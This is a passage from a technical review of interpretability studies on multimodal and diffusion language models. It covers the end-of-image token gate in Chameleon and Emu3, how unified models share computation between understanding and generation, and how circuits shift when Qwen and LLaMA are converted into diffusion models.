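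LLaVA, Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U show the reverse dependence, in that they rely on the image tokens rather than the end-of-image token. Without the end-of-image token, the COCO scores of Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U stayed within 0.01 of normal. Without the image tokens, they fell to 0.01 or 0.02. LLaVA's zero on VQAv2 probably overstates the loss of information. Many of the questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing alone should earn some points, and Pixtral and VILA-U still scored 0.37 and 0.39 with their image tokens blocked. LLaVA may have stopped giving usable answers. Judged against the Pixtral and VILA-U scores, Emu3's 0.42 is not far above what a model can get without seeing the picture.

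### Replacing its content

Knocking out a heavily attended token always risks this kind of disturbance. Activation patching avoids much of it because the token stays readable and only its content changes. Serra and colleagues grouped 20 kinds of animal into ten pairs, such as flamingo and great grey owl, and used 100 photographs of each kind. They ran the model on a photograph of one animal in a pair, saved the state of the end-of-image token at some layer, and inserted it at the same layer while the model processed a photograph of the other.

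They compared the resulting next-token probabilities $q$ with the probabilities $p$ for the animal that supplied the state:

$$\text{similarity} = \sum_i \min(q_i, p_i)$$

The score is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no token in common. It peaked at 0.86 in the Chameleon models and 0.70 in Emu3. The inserted animal became more probable than the one in the photograph in about 90% of cases for Chameleon and 75% for Emu3. The patch had no effect in LLaVA, and results for Janus and Pixtral were similar.

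The original photograph's image tokens remained in place during patching, so the end-of-image token can override them in Chameleon. The depth at which patching works also indicates when the information moves. Patching had little effect in the first third of the layers, before the summary had formed. In Chameleon, it stopped having an effect after about 70% of the depth, presumably because the last token had already copied the relevant information. The decline was more gradual in Emu3.

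The patching and knockout results together are strong evidence that Chameleon uses this token to name animals. The evidence is weaker for questions about detail, because the knockout effects were smaller and the patching experiment, which used one-word animal names, provides no evidence about such questions.

### How distributed is the other route?

Serra and colleagues describe image-to-text communication in LLaVA and Pixtral as distributed. Their knockout experiment shows that the text depends on the image tokens as a group. It doesn't show how many of those tokens matter or at what point their information reaches the text.

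In at least one text-output model, a small share of the image tokens matters far more than the rest. Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow*, ranked the image tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B by the attention between each token and the text, averaged over layers. Performance stayed stable when they blocked the text from attending to the lowest-ranked 90%, but blocking only the top 10% cut the score on TextVQA, which asks about words visible in photographs, by more than half. Scores fell less on questions about larger objects. The image tokens could still attend to one another, so the top 10% may have passed on information from the others.

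Blocking can even improve accuracy. For each picture, the researchers tried several blocking ratios and counted the picture as solved if any of them gave the right answer. On RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, this raised accuracy from 55.6% to 61.6%. The higher figure is an upper limit, because choosing the best ratio requires knowing the answer, and several attempts also give more chances to guess correctly.

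Text-output models also have more than one route from the picture to the answer. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) distinguish a direct route, in which the last token reads the image tokens, from a text-mediated route, in which the question tokens first absorb the visual information and the last token then reads them. They gave Qwen3-VL-4B pairs of pictures with the same question but different answers, then copied the states of the question tokens from one run into the other at every layer. As a result, the question tokens carried one answer and the image tokens carried the other.

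On natural photographs, the model's choice between the two depended on the task:

- When it had to recognize an object, its answer followed the image tokens in 97% of cases.
- When it had to say how two objects were placed relative to each other, its answer followed the question tokens in 91%.
- When it had to say where in the picture an object was, its answer followed the question tokens in 90%. With simple drawings of coloured shapes, it followed the image tokens every time.

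Phrasing the prompt as a multiple-choice question also shifted recognition towards the text-mediated route but hardly changed accuracy. The key findings held for LLaVA-1.5, InternVL3.5 and larger Qwen3-VL models.

Knockout alone would have wrongly suggested that the model does not use the direct link for recognition. When Salazar and colleagues cut this link at every layer, accuracy on natural photographs rose by 1.4 points, even though patching had shown that the model normally uses it. The model can do without the link because the question tokens hold a spare copy of the information. When the researchers replaced the photograph with noise and inserted question-token states from a run with the real photograph, the model still recognized the object in 82% of cases. A token in the Narrow Gate study could also appear unimportant only because the model has a backup. A backup does not explain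 the result for LLaVA's end-of-image token, because patching it had no effect either.

Judgements about safety seem to take the text-mediated route. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) traces how vision-language models reach different verdicts on paired inputs. Blocking the final token from reading any image tokens preserved at least 92% of the gap between the verdicts, whereas blocking the text after the image from reading them preserved only 24% to 56%. A route can span many tokens and still rely largely on a few attention heads. In the final step for text pairs, the 20 most important heads accounted for 33% to 59% of the gap, compared with 2% to 9% for 20 random heads. Most of these important heads also served the image pairs.

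The form of the answer affects how long a model needs the image. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) blocked Qwen2.5-VL-32B's access to the image at different moments. For short answers to counting questions, the model needed the image only while it processed the question. When it reasoned step by step, blocking access during the answer also reduced accuracy. On synthetic scenes, blocking access after 32 answer tokens reduced accuracy about two thirds as much as blocking it after the first token, and blocking it after 64 tokens had little effect. Supplying the relevant colours as text eliminated the loss in accuracy.

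The term "distributed" is accurate in that no single token is indispensable, but it does not describe one fixed pattern. An experiment that compares an image generator with a model that only describes images on a single task might find a difference that would not appear on another task.

### What causes the gate

The need to generate images does not by itself explain why some models form a gate. Janus and VILA-U both generate images, but they work normally when text tokens cannot attend to the end-of-image token. Serra and colleagues suggest that starting from a language model and using an image encoder aligned with text may be enough to prevent a gate.

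This leaves three candidate causes: an objective that includes image output, training from scratch, and a low-level image tokenizer. An objective can include image output by applying a loss to image tokens that follow text or to image tokens that precede it. Janus and VILA-U are evidence only about the first, but the masked-loss argument in the previous section depends on the second. When Wu, Zhang and colleagues pretrained VILA-U on image–text pairs, they applied the loss only to whichever came second, and in documents that interleave text and images they applied it only to the text. Wu, Chen and colleagues computed Janus's loss only on the text when the task was to interpret a picture. So neither model was trained to predict the image tokens of a picture placed before a question, and neither was LLaVA.

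*Emu3* (2024) reports that captions came before images in most of the model's pretraining data and after them in some, and that the loss weighted image tokens half as much as text tokens. Serra and colleagues say that Chameleon's loss also covers both kinds of token.

| Models | Can generate images | Loss on images before text | Trained from scratch | Low-level image codes | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
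| Chameleon, Emu3 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Janus, VILA-U | yes | no | no | no | no |
| LLaVA, Pixtral | no | no | no | no | no |

A model can therefore generate images without having a gate. The other three properties always occur together in these models, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Janus and VILA-U behave as the masked-loss argument predicts, so they are weak evidence against a role for the objective.

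The tokenizer plausibly explains the gate. VQ-GAN codes start with almost no class information, so the transformer has to store the meaning it assembles somewhere, and the end-of-image token is a natural place. With SigLIP, text tokens can draw that meaning directly from the image tokens from the start. Discreteness alone does not produce a gate, because VILA-U has none even though its image tokens are also discrete codes. Unlike VQ-GAN's, its codes match captions.

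*Where Hallucinations Live* (Hegde, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the way images enter a model can change its internal processing even when the language model stays the same. The researchers froze the language model and image encoder of LLaVA-1.6 and trained only the projector, the small network that connects the two. They compared two versions of the projector, one that rounded each image vector to the nearest entry in a list of 16,384 codes and one that was an ordinary MLP. They trained both for 2,000 steps on the same 50,000 captioned pictures.

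The researchers then disturbed the image vectors and measured how far the residual stream moved relative to its normal size. It moved by up to 1.28 in the first eight layers and 1.12 in later layers with the rounding projector, compared with 0.21 and 0.11 with the MLP. In the first layer, the last prompt token attended to the image nearly equally in both versions, so an attention map would not have shown the difference. The two versions differed in slightly more than the rounding, because the rounding projector was linear and the MLP was not.

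Hegde and colleagues studied early-layer processing, not the end-of-image token. Their test groups Chameleon with VILA-U but not Emu3, whereas the Narrow Gate study groups Chameleon with Emu3 but not VILA-U. Two models can therefore share one part of their routing and differ in another.

*Where a New Concept Must Enter* (2026) also suggests that the encoder matters. In the two of four unified models that had a semantic image encoder, an edit could use the internal state for a picture of a concept to make the model generate that concept. In the other two, the editing method itself worked, but the path for interpreting images provided no usable state.

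The effect of training from scratch is harder to assess. A model that begins as a language model inherits attention heads that already gather content from many earlier words, and these heads may easily adapt to process image tokens the same way, whereas a model trained on images and text from the first step has no such heads to inherit. The comparison doesn't test this idea, because both models trained from scratch also used VQ-GAN codes.

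Several comparisons would separate the candidates:

- To separate the starting point from the tokenizer, researchers could run the end-of-image knockout on a model that began as a language model but reads low-level codes. Liquid, which is built on Google's Gemma, may qualify, but Hegde and colleagues tested only its early-layer pattern. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes another candidate, which extends the text model Apertus 1.0 with codes from a tokenizer that learned only to rebuild pixels. It also closes each image with an end marker.
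- To isolate the objective, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same sequences, with a loss on the image tokens in one copy and not in the other. Initialization, data, attention mask and encoder would then all be equal. A gate that appeared only in the first copy would be direct evidence for the objective.
- The developers of Emu3 have released something close to this. From one pretrained model they made a generation variant, with the loss only on image tokens, and a chat variant, with the loss only on text. The two share a starting point and a tokenizer, though not their post-training data.

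Anole is Chameleon-7B with further training to generate images. Hegde and colleagues summed the attention that the last prompt token gives to image tokens across all heads in the first eight layers. The total, which cannot exceed 256, was 22 in Chameleon and 111 in Anole. This hints that training a model to generate images might increase its attention to image tokens in early layers. The two models use the same encoder, but the training data changed along with the objective, so the objective alone may not explain the difference. The measure also doesn't test whether this attention affects the model's output.

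Emu3's weaker and less consistent gate could result from its pretraining or from later fine-tuning. Serra and colleagues wanted a version that could both generate and interpret images, so they fine-tuned the generation variant themselves. They used 37,500 examples from the VQAv2 and COCO training sets and 150,000 from LLaVA-Instruct, a collection of conversations about pictures. The model they tested had therefore recently been trained on two of the test tasks.

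### Training the gate away

Serra and colleagues also showed that fine-tuning can remove the gate after pretraining without reducing performance. They fine-tuned Chameleon-7B and Emu3 while preventing the text from reading the end-of-image token, so the models could reduce the loss only by getting the image's content to the text some other way.

The intervention was small, with one pass through 15,000 examples (half from LLaVA-Instruct and half from VQAv2) in batches of 128, or about 117 updates. The updates changed only small matrices added to the frozen original weights, a method called LoRA. So few updates are unlikely to have taught the models to interpret pictures from scratch. Most of what the new route needed was probably already there, and training made the models use it when processing text.

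Ordinary fine-tuning did not have this effect. The fine-tuning that prepared Emu3 for the study used more than twelve times as many examples, all about interpreting images, but Emu3 still lost half its COCO score when text tokens could not attend to the end-of-image token. Fine-tuning probably left the existing route in place because it already worked, so replacing it would have done little to reduce the loss. An objective focused on understanding images can therefore preserve a route from earlier training, and changing the attention mask can remove that route even when the objective stays the same.

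Changing only the input side may not be enough to reverse the early-layer pattern in VILA-U. Hegde and colleagues trained a new adapter that supplied continuous SigLIP vectors in place of codes, but the pattern was still there after 2,000 steps. They conclude that it is in the weights of the language model, which this training did not change, and say that a longer run with those weights unfrozen might remove it.

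## Understanding and generation inside one unified model

A unified multimodal model can both interpret and generate pictures, so comparing its runs on the two tasks avoids some of the confounds of comparing separate models. The comparison shows how a network trained for both tasks divides its computation.

### How much the two tasks share

Developers separate the two tasks to different degrees:

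- Emu3 uses one set of image codes and one transformer for both tasks.
- Janus-Pro, like Janus, shares the transformer but uses a separate image encoder for each task.
- BAGEL has two sets of weights, called experts, in each of its 28 layers. One expert processes text and the pictures that the model interprets, and the other processes the picture that the model is generating. Attention connects the two at every layer, so the new picture can still draw on the prompt. BAGEL generates by flow matching, a form of denoising in which the network learns to predict the direction from random noise to a real picture.

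*Where a New Concept Must Enter* measures how much understanding and generation share parameters by dividing the number of parameters that both tasks use by the number that at least one uses. Janus-Pro scores 0.87. BAGEL scores 0.50, because interpreting a picture uses one expert and generating a picture uses both.

A transformer that processes both text and images can use a different training objective for each. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) describes Show-o2 and HunyuanImage-3.0 as models that send text and image tokens through one transformer but generate images by diffusion or flow matching.

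### Attention between text and pictures

*AIA* (2025) compares how strongly text and image tokens attend to each other in the two tasks. Its measure, cross-modal intensity, is

$$I_\ell = \frac{1}{HQ}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A_{qk}^{\ell,h}$$

where $A$ is the attention weight at layer $\ell$ and $H$ is the number of heads. In image generation, $q$ runs over the $Q$ image tokens and $k$ over the $K$ text tokens. In interpretation, the two kinds of token swap places. If a layer has one head and two image tokens, which give 50% and 30% of their attention to the prompt, its intensity is 0.4.

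The researchers averaged this measure over 100 samples per model and plotted it by layer. The profiles of the two tasks were negatively correlated in Emu3, Janus-Pro and BAGEL, meaning that layers with high intensity in one task tended to have low intensity in the other.

They then compared these profiles with those of two strong reference models. Qwen3-VL-8B, which only interprets images, gave little attention to image tokens in any layer. HunyuanImage-3.0 gave about 40% of its attention to text in most layers, then much less in the final ones. The more a model separated the two tasks, the closer its profiles came to these references, but the negative correlation remained. The researchers conclude that separation lets each task behave more as it would in a specialized model but does not remove the conflict between the tasks.

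The evidence for this conclusion is weak in several respects:

- The standard deviation across the 100 samples was 0.02 for Janus-Pro and 0.03 for BAGEL, but 0.13 for Emu3. That is large for a quantity that mostly lies between 0.1 and 0.4.
- The models differ in training data, encoder and generation method as well as in how much they separate the tasks.
- The reference for generation, HunyuanImage-3.0, is itself a unified model with a shared transformer, so separate parameters can't be necessary for its profile.
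- The profile also depends on the attention mask. Generators with bidirectional attention kept a steady intensity across layers, while the causal generator SimpleAR did not.

Opposite profiles also need not mean that the two tasks conflict. The two curves measure attention in different directions, one from picture to text and the other from text to picture, and the researchers suggest that opposite profiles may be the right behaviour for a unified model. Average attention also doesn't show which information the model uses. Chameleon's image tokens, for example, receive heavy attention but contain almost no information.

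### Training towards a target profile

The researchers also changed the profiles directly, by adding a penalty to the next-token loss. For each layer they set a target intensity $T_\ell$, based on the reference models, and a tolerance $\delta_\ell$. The attention interaction alignment (AIA) loss averages this penalty over the layers:

$$\begin{cases}\tfrac{1}{2}(I_\ell-T_\ell)^2 & \text{if } |I_\ell-T_\ell|\le\delta_\ell\\[2pt] \delta_\ell\,|I_\ell-T_\ell|-\tfrac{1}{2}\delta_\ell^2 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

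In the first ten layers, the target intensity for generation is 0.4 and the tolerance is 0.2. A layer with an intensity of 0.1 is 0.3 below the target, so its penalty is 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.02 = 0.04. The penalty grows linearly beyond the tolerance, so layers far from their target do not dominate training.

The researchers trained each model on the same data with and without this loss. MMMU and MMBench test image understanding, while GenEval and DPG test whether generated images match their prompts.

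| Model | AIA loss | MMMU | MMBench | GenEval | DPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emu3 | no | 31.6 | 61.4 | 0.60 | 79.24 |
| | yes | 35.7 | 64.8 | 0.67 | 81.20 |
| Janus-Pro | no | 40.7 | 71.5 | 0.80 | 84.19 |
| | yes | 42.1 | 75.6 | 0.81 | 84.49 |

Emu3 gained more on most tests, although its generation profile matched only the target's general shape, not its values. When the generation target came from the image generator FLUX, Janus-Pro's GenEval score fell to 0.76, below its score without the loss. The benefit therefore depends on the choice of target, not just on constraining attention.

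This is causal evidence that the added loss improves the models. It doesn't show that information took a new route, or that the change in attention produced the improvement. Knockouts before and after training could test both claims.

### Joint training in three designs

Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026) controlled much more of the training in *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*. All their models started from the language model Qwen3-1.7B, read raw image patches and produced pixels, with no pretrained image encoder or tokenizer. The models trained for 210,000 steps, with next-token prediction for text and flow matching for images. The attention mask was causal across the sequence and bidirectional within each image.

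In the dense design, all tokens passed through the language model's weights. In the modality-decoupled design, text tokens still used those weights, but all image tokens passed through a second, randomly initialized branch. The researchers trained one model of each design on understanding data, one on generation data and one on both. They later added a task-decoupled design, in which only the image tokens being generated had their own branch, much as in BAGEL.

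In the results, "OCR" covers questions about documents and charts, and "visual" covers perception and spatial reasoning. GenEval2 checks the content of generated pictures, and HPSv3 predicts how much people would like them.

| Design | Training | OCR | Visual | GenEval2 | DPG | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | one task | 71.96 | 60.72 | 51.16 | 79.11 | 7.05 |
| | both | 72.12 | 61.77 | 51.03 | 78.12 | 5.92 |
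| Modality-decoupled | one task | 66.84 | 59.54 | 57.55 | 82.06 | 7.72 |
| | both | 62.11 | 57.49 | 63.47 | 83.09 | 7.97 |
| Task-decoupled | both | 72.09 | 62.38 | 63.96 | 82.31 | 7.90 |

Joint training slightly helped understanding and hurt generation in the dense model, but did the reverse in the modality-decoupled model. The dense model's generation worsened mainly in how appealing its images were, since its GenEval2 score barely changed. The same pair of objectives can therefore help or hurt a task depending on which weights the image tokens pass through.

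Wu and colleagues suggest that the pretrained language weights favour understanding in the dense model. This is plausible, but the modality-decoupled design both separated image tokens from text and gave them untrained weights. Testing a second branch copied from the language model would show which change mattered.

Even the objective that lost out contributed something useful. In the dense design, probes that used the internal states to classify pictures, outline objects and estimate depth did better after joint training, mostly in the early and middle layers. In the modality-decoupled design, joint training made the states of generated pictures more similar to those of their captions. These are descriptive results about what the states contain.

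The task-decoupled model avoided both trade-offs, but separate weights may not be the only reason. The researchers devoted an additional 20% of its training mixture to reconstructing partly masked pictures. They do not report versions of this design trained on only one task.

Another experiment comes closer to isolating the objective. Starting from the task-decoupled model, the researchers trained one version on geometry problems alone, a second that also learned to draw and edit geometric diagrams, and a third that received the same diagrams but had to describe them or the edits in words. Accuracy on Geometry3K was 59.9% with problems alone, 63.6% with descriptions and 65.4% with drawing. On MathVerse, descriptions lowered accuracy from 60.1% to 59.1%, while drawing raised it to 63.2%. Drawing also gave the highest accuracy on MathVista, but descriptions gave slightly higher accuracy than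 drawing on PGPS9K.

The second and third versions used the same source material, so it can't explain the difference between them. But changing the output also sent the diagrams through different weights, because this design has a separate branch for generation.

### Where a new concept has to enter

Joint training on understanding and generation doesn't show whether a model uses what it learned from one task to do the other, because the two tasks' training data overlap. *Where a New Concept Must Enter* avoids this overlap by teaching BAGEL invented names for 56 computer-rendered objects through only one task, then testing it on the other.

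In one experiment, the researchers froze all the weights and edited the residual stream at the positions of the invented name. They rotated the name's state towards the average state that BAGEL computes when it interprets pictures of the object. They prompted BAGEL to draw "a photo of a" followed by the name, and used an image encoder to determine which of 24 objects the result most resembled, so chance accuracy was 0.04.

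Accuracy with the edit was 0.32 at layer 0, 0.58 at layer 7 and 0.37 at layer 10. At layer 14 it was 0.04, the same as without any edit. A control edit of the same size, using another object's state, gave 0.00 because the model drew the wrong object, so the result at layer 7 depends on the inserted content, not just on the disturbance. The same kind of edit in Janus-Pro also worked best in the early layers and had little effect by half depth.

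A shared layer is not automatically a useful place to insert information, even at layer 14, where half the network is still ahead. The researchers argue that a concept must enter early enough for later shared layers to process it. The generation expert may instead read the object's identity from the name in the early layers, so that a later edit comes after that transfer. The researchers deleted layers before and after the edit, but the results didn't show which explanation is correct. Blocking the new picture from attending to the name at selected layers would test this more directly.

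Accuracy varied differently with layer depth when the researchers changed the model's weights. They trained small added weights to align the name with the object, and accuracy peaked at about 0.80 with the target at layer 10 and 0.81 with the target at layer 14. This is consistent with the first experiment, because the gradient from a target at layer 14 can also change earlier layers.

The results also depend on which weights within a layer are changed. When the researchers taught the names through captioning and changed only the shared expert's attention weights, BAGEL recognized the correct name in 98% of cases but drew the right object in only 8%. Changing only the shared MLP weights raised these figures to 99% and 34%. They attribute the attention-only result to a shortcut in which the model attends from the picture to the name, which it never does when given only a text prompt.

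A related test kept the total number of added weights fixed but moved most of them from the shared expert to the generation expert. Recognition stayed perfect, but transfer to drawing fell from 0.53 to 0.24. Good performance on the trained task therefore does not show that the model can apply what it learned to the other task.

### Which parts tolerate pruning

If two tasks use different parts of a network, removing a part should affect them differently. *Understanding and Harnessing Sparsity in Unified Multimodal Models* (He, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on BAGEL, Ming-Omni and Qwen-Image. Each model has an understanding component, which processes the prompt, and a generation component, which produces the picture.

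He and colleagues scored each MLP neuron by its average activation multiplied by the size of its output weights, then removed the lowest-scoring ones. When they removed half the neurons of the understanding component, the GenEval score fell from 0.92 to 0.90 in Qwen-Image, from 0.82 to 0.79 in Ming-Omni, and from 0.86 to 0.63 in BAGEL. They attribute BAGEL's larger loss to the attention that connects its two components at every layer.

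Understanding tasks depended more on the same component. Removing half of the component's MLP layers in BAGEL reduced the model's perception score on the MME benchmark from 1,685 to 305, whereas image generation in BAGEL and Qwen-Image tolerated the removal of half the layers. If most of the removed layers were late ones, this tolerance would fit the failure of the concept edit at layer 14, since both would mean that image generation relies mainly on early text states.

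The two tasks also use partly different neurons within the understanding component. The researchers selected the most important half of the neurons for each task and found relatively little overlap. BAGEL scored 79.2 on MMBench when they pruned it using examples from understanding tasks, and 74.8 when they used examples from generation. The gap is modest, so the neurons that matter for generation must still support much of the understanding task.

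The generation component was much more sensitive to pruning, and removing half its width distorted objects and textures. Different neurons were active for different prompts and denoising steps, so a single picture does not necessarily need all of them. When the researchers trained BAGEL to select groups of neurons for each input, it scored 0.88 on GenEval with about half of the component's neurons active. A fixed cut removes neurons that other pictures need, so pruning is a poor guide to the size of the route for any single picture.

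### Whether knowledge crosses between tasks

BAGEL's learning of invented names transferred between recognition and drawing in both directions. Training on captions gave it 54% of the improvement in drawing that direct training would have given. Training on drawing gave it 36% of the possible improvement in recognizing the name. These estimates are too uncertain to conclude that one direction transfers more.

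Training on drawing only partly transferred to naming. After this training, BAGEL chose the right name from four options in 60% of cases, up from 25%. When the prompt listed no options, it scored the correct name highest among eight in only 14% of cases, the same as before training, compared with 94% after training on captions. The loss explains the difference, because the name was always part of the input during drawing and the model never had to predict it.

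*Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026) describes a similar earlier finding, called modal aphasia, in which models learn to reproduce pictures accurately but can't reliably describe them from memory.

Unified models rarely use facts learned as text when they generate images. In *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?*, Niu, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the understanding side of four models on profiles of fictional people, then asked for pictures that required this knowledge, such as one of a person's favourite fruit. Success rates were 16% for Blip3o, 8% for Qwen-Image, 6% for BAGEL and 4% for Janus-Pro. When BAGEL first reasoned in words, its rate rose to 44%.

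A difference between the tasks may explain why this result seems to conflict with the 54% transfer for invented names. A name linked to an object's appearance can guide drawing directly, but in the fruit task the model must first recall "strawberries" from the person's name. That recall may finish too deep in the network for the generation expert to use it. Written reasoning would solve the problem by returning the word to the first layer as input. No experiment has yet tested this explanation.

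Evidence on broader skills is mixed. According to *UMM-JEPA* (2026), earlier controlled studies show that understanding data helps generation, while generation data does not consistently help understanding. Wu and colleagues' dense model showed the opposite pattern. The amount of data may explain some of the disagreement. *Where a New Concept Must Enter* cites an experiment in which generation data added 5.0 points to understanding with 1 million understanding examples, but only 0.4 points with 7 million.

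*UniG2U-Bench* (Wen, Li et al., 2026) compared unified models with the understanding-only models they were built from, or with the closest substitute. The unified models generally did worse, and drawing an intermediate picture before answering usually lowered their accuracy further. The unified models did better on some tasks involving spatial reasoning, visual illusions or several rounds of reasoning. Because unified training also brings new data, these comparisons can't show that the generation objective alone caused the losses.

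Sometimes a unified model already contains useful information that its understanding path cannot access. *What Generation Knows* (Ru, Lian and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of pictures that differed in one small detail. In all six models and for all four kinds of change, the image features used for generation responded more strongly to the detail than those used for understanding. The researchers then added a module that let text states read compressed generation features. On VStar-Bench, a test of fine visual detail, BAGEL scored 47.1 with the module and 39.3 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same question-answering data.

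The extra detail behind this advantage could come from the pixel-reconstruction encoders that many unified models use for generation, rather than from the generation objective.

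## Turning a next-token predictor into a diffusion model

Text-only models have no image encoder that could explain the differences between them, and some pairs also share starting weights. A masked diffusion model is a language model that fills in masked tokens over several steps, using the context on both sides. Training one from random weights takes a lot of compute, so developers often take a finished next-token predictor and continue training it with the new objective. Dream-7B was made this way from Qwen2.5-7B, and DiffuLLaMA-7B from LLaMA-2-7B. These two pairs are the closest available examples of training the same starting weights with two different objectives.

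### How the conversion works

Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Dream 7B*, converted Qwen as follows:

1. They copied Qwen's weights into a network of the same shape.
2. They replaced the causal attention mask with full attention, so that every position can read every other.
3. For each training text, they drew a noise level $t$ between 0 and 1 and hid each token behind a mask symbol with probability $t$.
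4. They trained the network to predict the hidden tokens, using a denoising loss that scores only those tokens.
5. They continued for 580 billion tokens of text, mathematics and code.

Denoising losses of this kind usually multiply a text's loss by $1/t$. A 100-token text has about 10 hidden tokens at $t=0.1$ and 90 at $t=0.9$, and the weight makes the text count about equally in both cases. Dream instead weights each hidden token separately, with larger weights for tokens close to visible ones. To write an answer, the model starts with a row of mask symbols and fills them in over several passes.

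Removing the causal mask makes the loss jump, because attention heads that had received only earlier tokens now also receive later ones. In a trial with a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the loss still stayed below that of a randomly initialized network throughout 200 billion tokens of training. Ye and colleagues also found that a high learning rate quickly destroyed what the weights had learned about left-to-right text, while a low one made it harder to learn denoising. How much of Qwen's routing survives may therefore depend on the learning rate as well as the objective.

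Dream keeps the shift used in next-token prediction, where the state at each position predicts the following token instead of its own. If training hides "in" in "Paris is in France", Dream still predicts it from the state at "is", which can now also use information from "France". The shift may not be needed. *Efficient-DLM* (Fu, Whalen and colleagues, 2025) converted the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B with and without it. Dropping the shift raised average accuracy slightly, from 18.1% to 19.3% with full attention and from 37.7% to 38.4% in the paper's best recipe. The upper layers can evidently learn to predict a different position within 50 billion tokens.

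The attention mask can also change gradually. DiffuLLaMA's training let each position attend to a random and growing share of the later tokens until none were blocked. *From Next-Token to Next-Block* (2025) criticizes this method because a random subset of the future gives a token incomplete and possibly misleading context. It proposes starting with small blocks of tokens that can attend to one another, then enlarging the blocks.

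### Which edges survive

Kong and colleagues compared each original model with its diffusion version on four tasks:

- Indirect object identification is the Mary-and-John task.
- Greater-than asks for a later year, as in "The movie was released in the year 1975. It became popular in the year".
- Countdown asks for an expression that reaches a target. With 4, 6 and 8 and the target 24, a solution is 6 × (8 − 4).
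- Semantic infilling removes a phrase from the middle of a sentence, such as "fresh vegetables" from a sentence about a chef making soup.

They scored the connections, or edges, with EAP-IG and kept the 1,000 with the largest absolute scores for each model and task. For each pair, they used 500 prompts that both models had answered correctly. If two sets of 1,000 edges have $s$ edges in common, their Jaccard overlap is

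$$J = \frac{s}{2000 - s}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{2000\,J}{1+J}$$

An overlap of 0.193 therefore means about 324 shared edges out of 1,000, and an overlap of 0.008 means about 16.

The second measure is the centre of gravity, which gives the average depth of the circuit:

$$\text{CoG} = \frac{\sum_l l\,A_l}{\sum_l A_l}$$

$A_l$ is the total score of the components in layer $l$. If layer 2 has a total of 3, layer 10 has a total of 1 and every other layer has a total of 0, the centre of gravity is $(2\times3 + 10\times1)/4 = 4$.

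| Task | Pair | Edge overlap | Shared edges | CoG, next-token model | CoG, diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Qwen/Dream | 0.193 | 324 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| | LLaMA/DiffuLLaMA | 0.088 | 162 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Greater-than | Qwen/Dream | 0.290 | 450 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| | LLaMA/DiffuLLaMA | 0.054 | 102 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen/Dream | 0.008 | 16 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| | LLaMA/DiffuLLaMA | 0.032 | 62 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
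| Semantic infilling | Qwen/Dream | 0.225 | 367 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| | LLaMA/DiffuLLaMA | 0.018 | 35 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues call the first two tasks causal, because the text before the answer is enough to determine it, and the last two global, because the answer depends on constraints across the whole sequence. They conclude that conversion largely preserves the inherited paths on causal tasks but reorganizes them much more on global tasks, where it also moves the computation to earlier layers.

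Even the lowest overlap, 0.008, is above chance, since a model of this size has several hundred thousand edges and two random sets of 1,000 would share at most about three.

It is harder to say what overlap would count as full preservation. Méloux and colleagues found an average overlap of only 0.56 between circuits from a single model when they resampled the prompts. Kong and colleagues report confidence intervals for the overlap between models, but these don't show how much either model's circuit would change with new prompts. Their 1,000 edges also have a faithfulness of 0.6, below the 0.85 that Hanna and colleagues looked for, and Kong and colleagues describe the edges as summaries, not complete circuits.

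The Qwen pair has higher overlap on three of the four tasks, but this difference may have little to do with the conversion. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared Qwen2.5, where several attention heads share keys and values, with Pythia, where each head has its own. Qwen's circuits were concentrated in one or two heads, while Pythia's spread over tens to hundreds and changed with input difficulty. LLaMA-2-7B has the same kind of attention as Pythia, so its circuits may overlap less even without retraining.

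### A shift towards the early layers

The change in depth is the clearest result. On Countdown, the centre of gravity moved from layer 16.5 in Qwen to layer 4.8 in Dream (95% interval for the change, −12.2 to −11.1). The shift from LLaMA to DiffuLLaMA was almost the same. The pattern also held when the researchers kept fewer edges or changed the number of denoising steps.

The circuits come only from puzzles that both models solved, so Dream's higher accuracy on Countdown (47.7% against Qwen's 23.6%) doesn't explain the shift. These puzzles were 20.3% of the total, which is most of the ones Qwen solved. Dream seems to compute even these answers differently.

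To test causation, Kong and colleagues set the highest-ranked attention heads and MLP dimensions in layers 2 to 8 to zero. Accuracy on Countdown fell from 91.2% to 35.2%, but only to 89.4% when they removed the same number of random or late-layer components. The 91.2% baseline is far above Dream's 47.7% on the full set, so this test presumably used selected puzzles. The result shows that the diffusion model depends on those early components. Showing that it depends on them more than its parent does would require removing the same components from Qwen or LLaMA, since many transformers depend heavily on their early layers.

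The shift may be due to the number of tokens the diffusion models fill in, as well as or instead of planning. They fill in one token for the indirect object, two for the year, three or four for the missing phrase and 12 or 13 for Countdown, with as many denoising steps as tokens. In both pairs, the centre of gravity moves earlier as this number grows. From Qwen to Dream, it moves 2.9 layers later for the indirect object, then 4.3, 9.9 and 11.7 layers earlier for the other three tasks, in that order. The early layers may be handling the many masked positions, which a next-token predictor never encounters.

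Small diffusion models perform one such computation early. *Induction in Both Directions* (Catruna and Radoi, 2026) found that a probe could read the fraction of masked tokens from the state at a single position after the first attention layer. Changing that state along the corresponding direction changed how uncertain the model's predictions were. Repeating the Countdown comparison with all but one token of the solution filled in would separate the effect of the task from the effect of the masks.

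### Does the causal–global split hold?

To avoid sorting the tasks by intuition, Kong and colleagues used an entropy gap:

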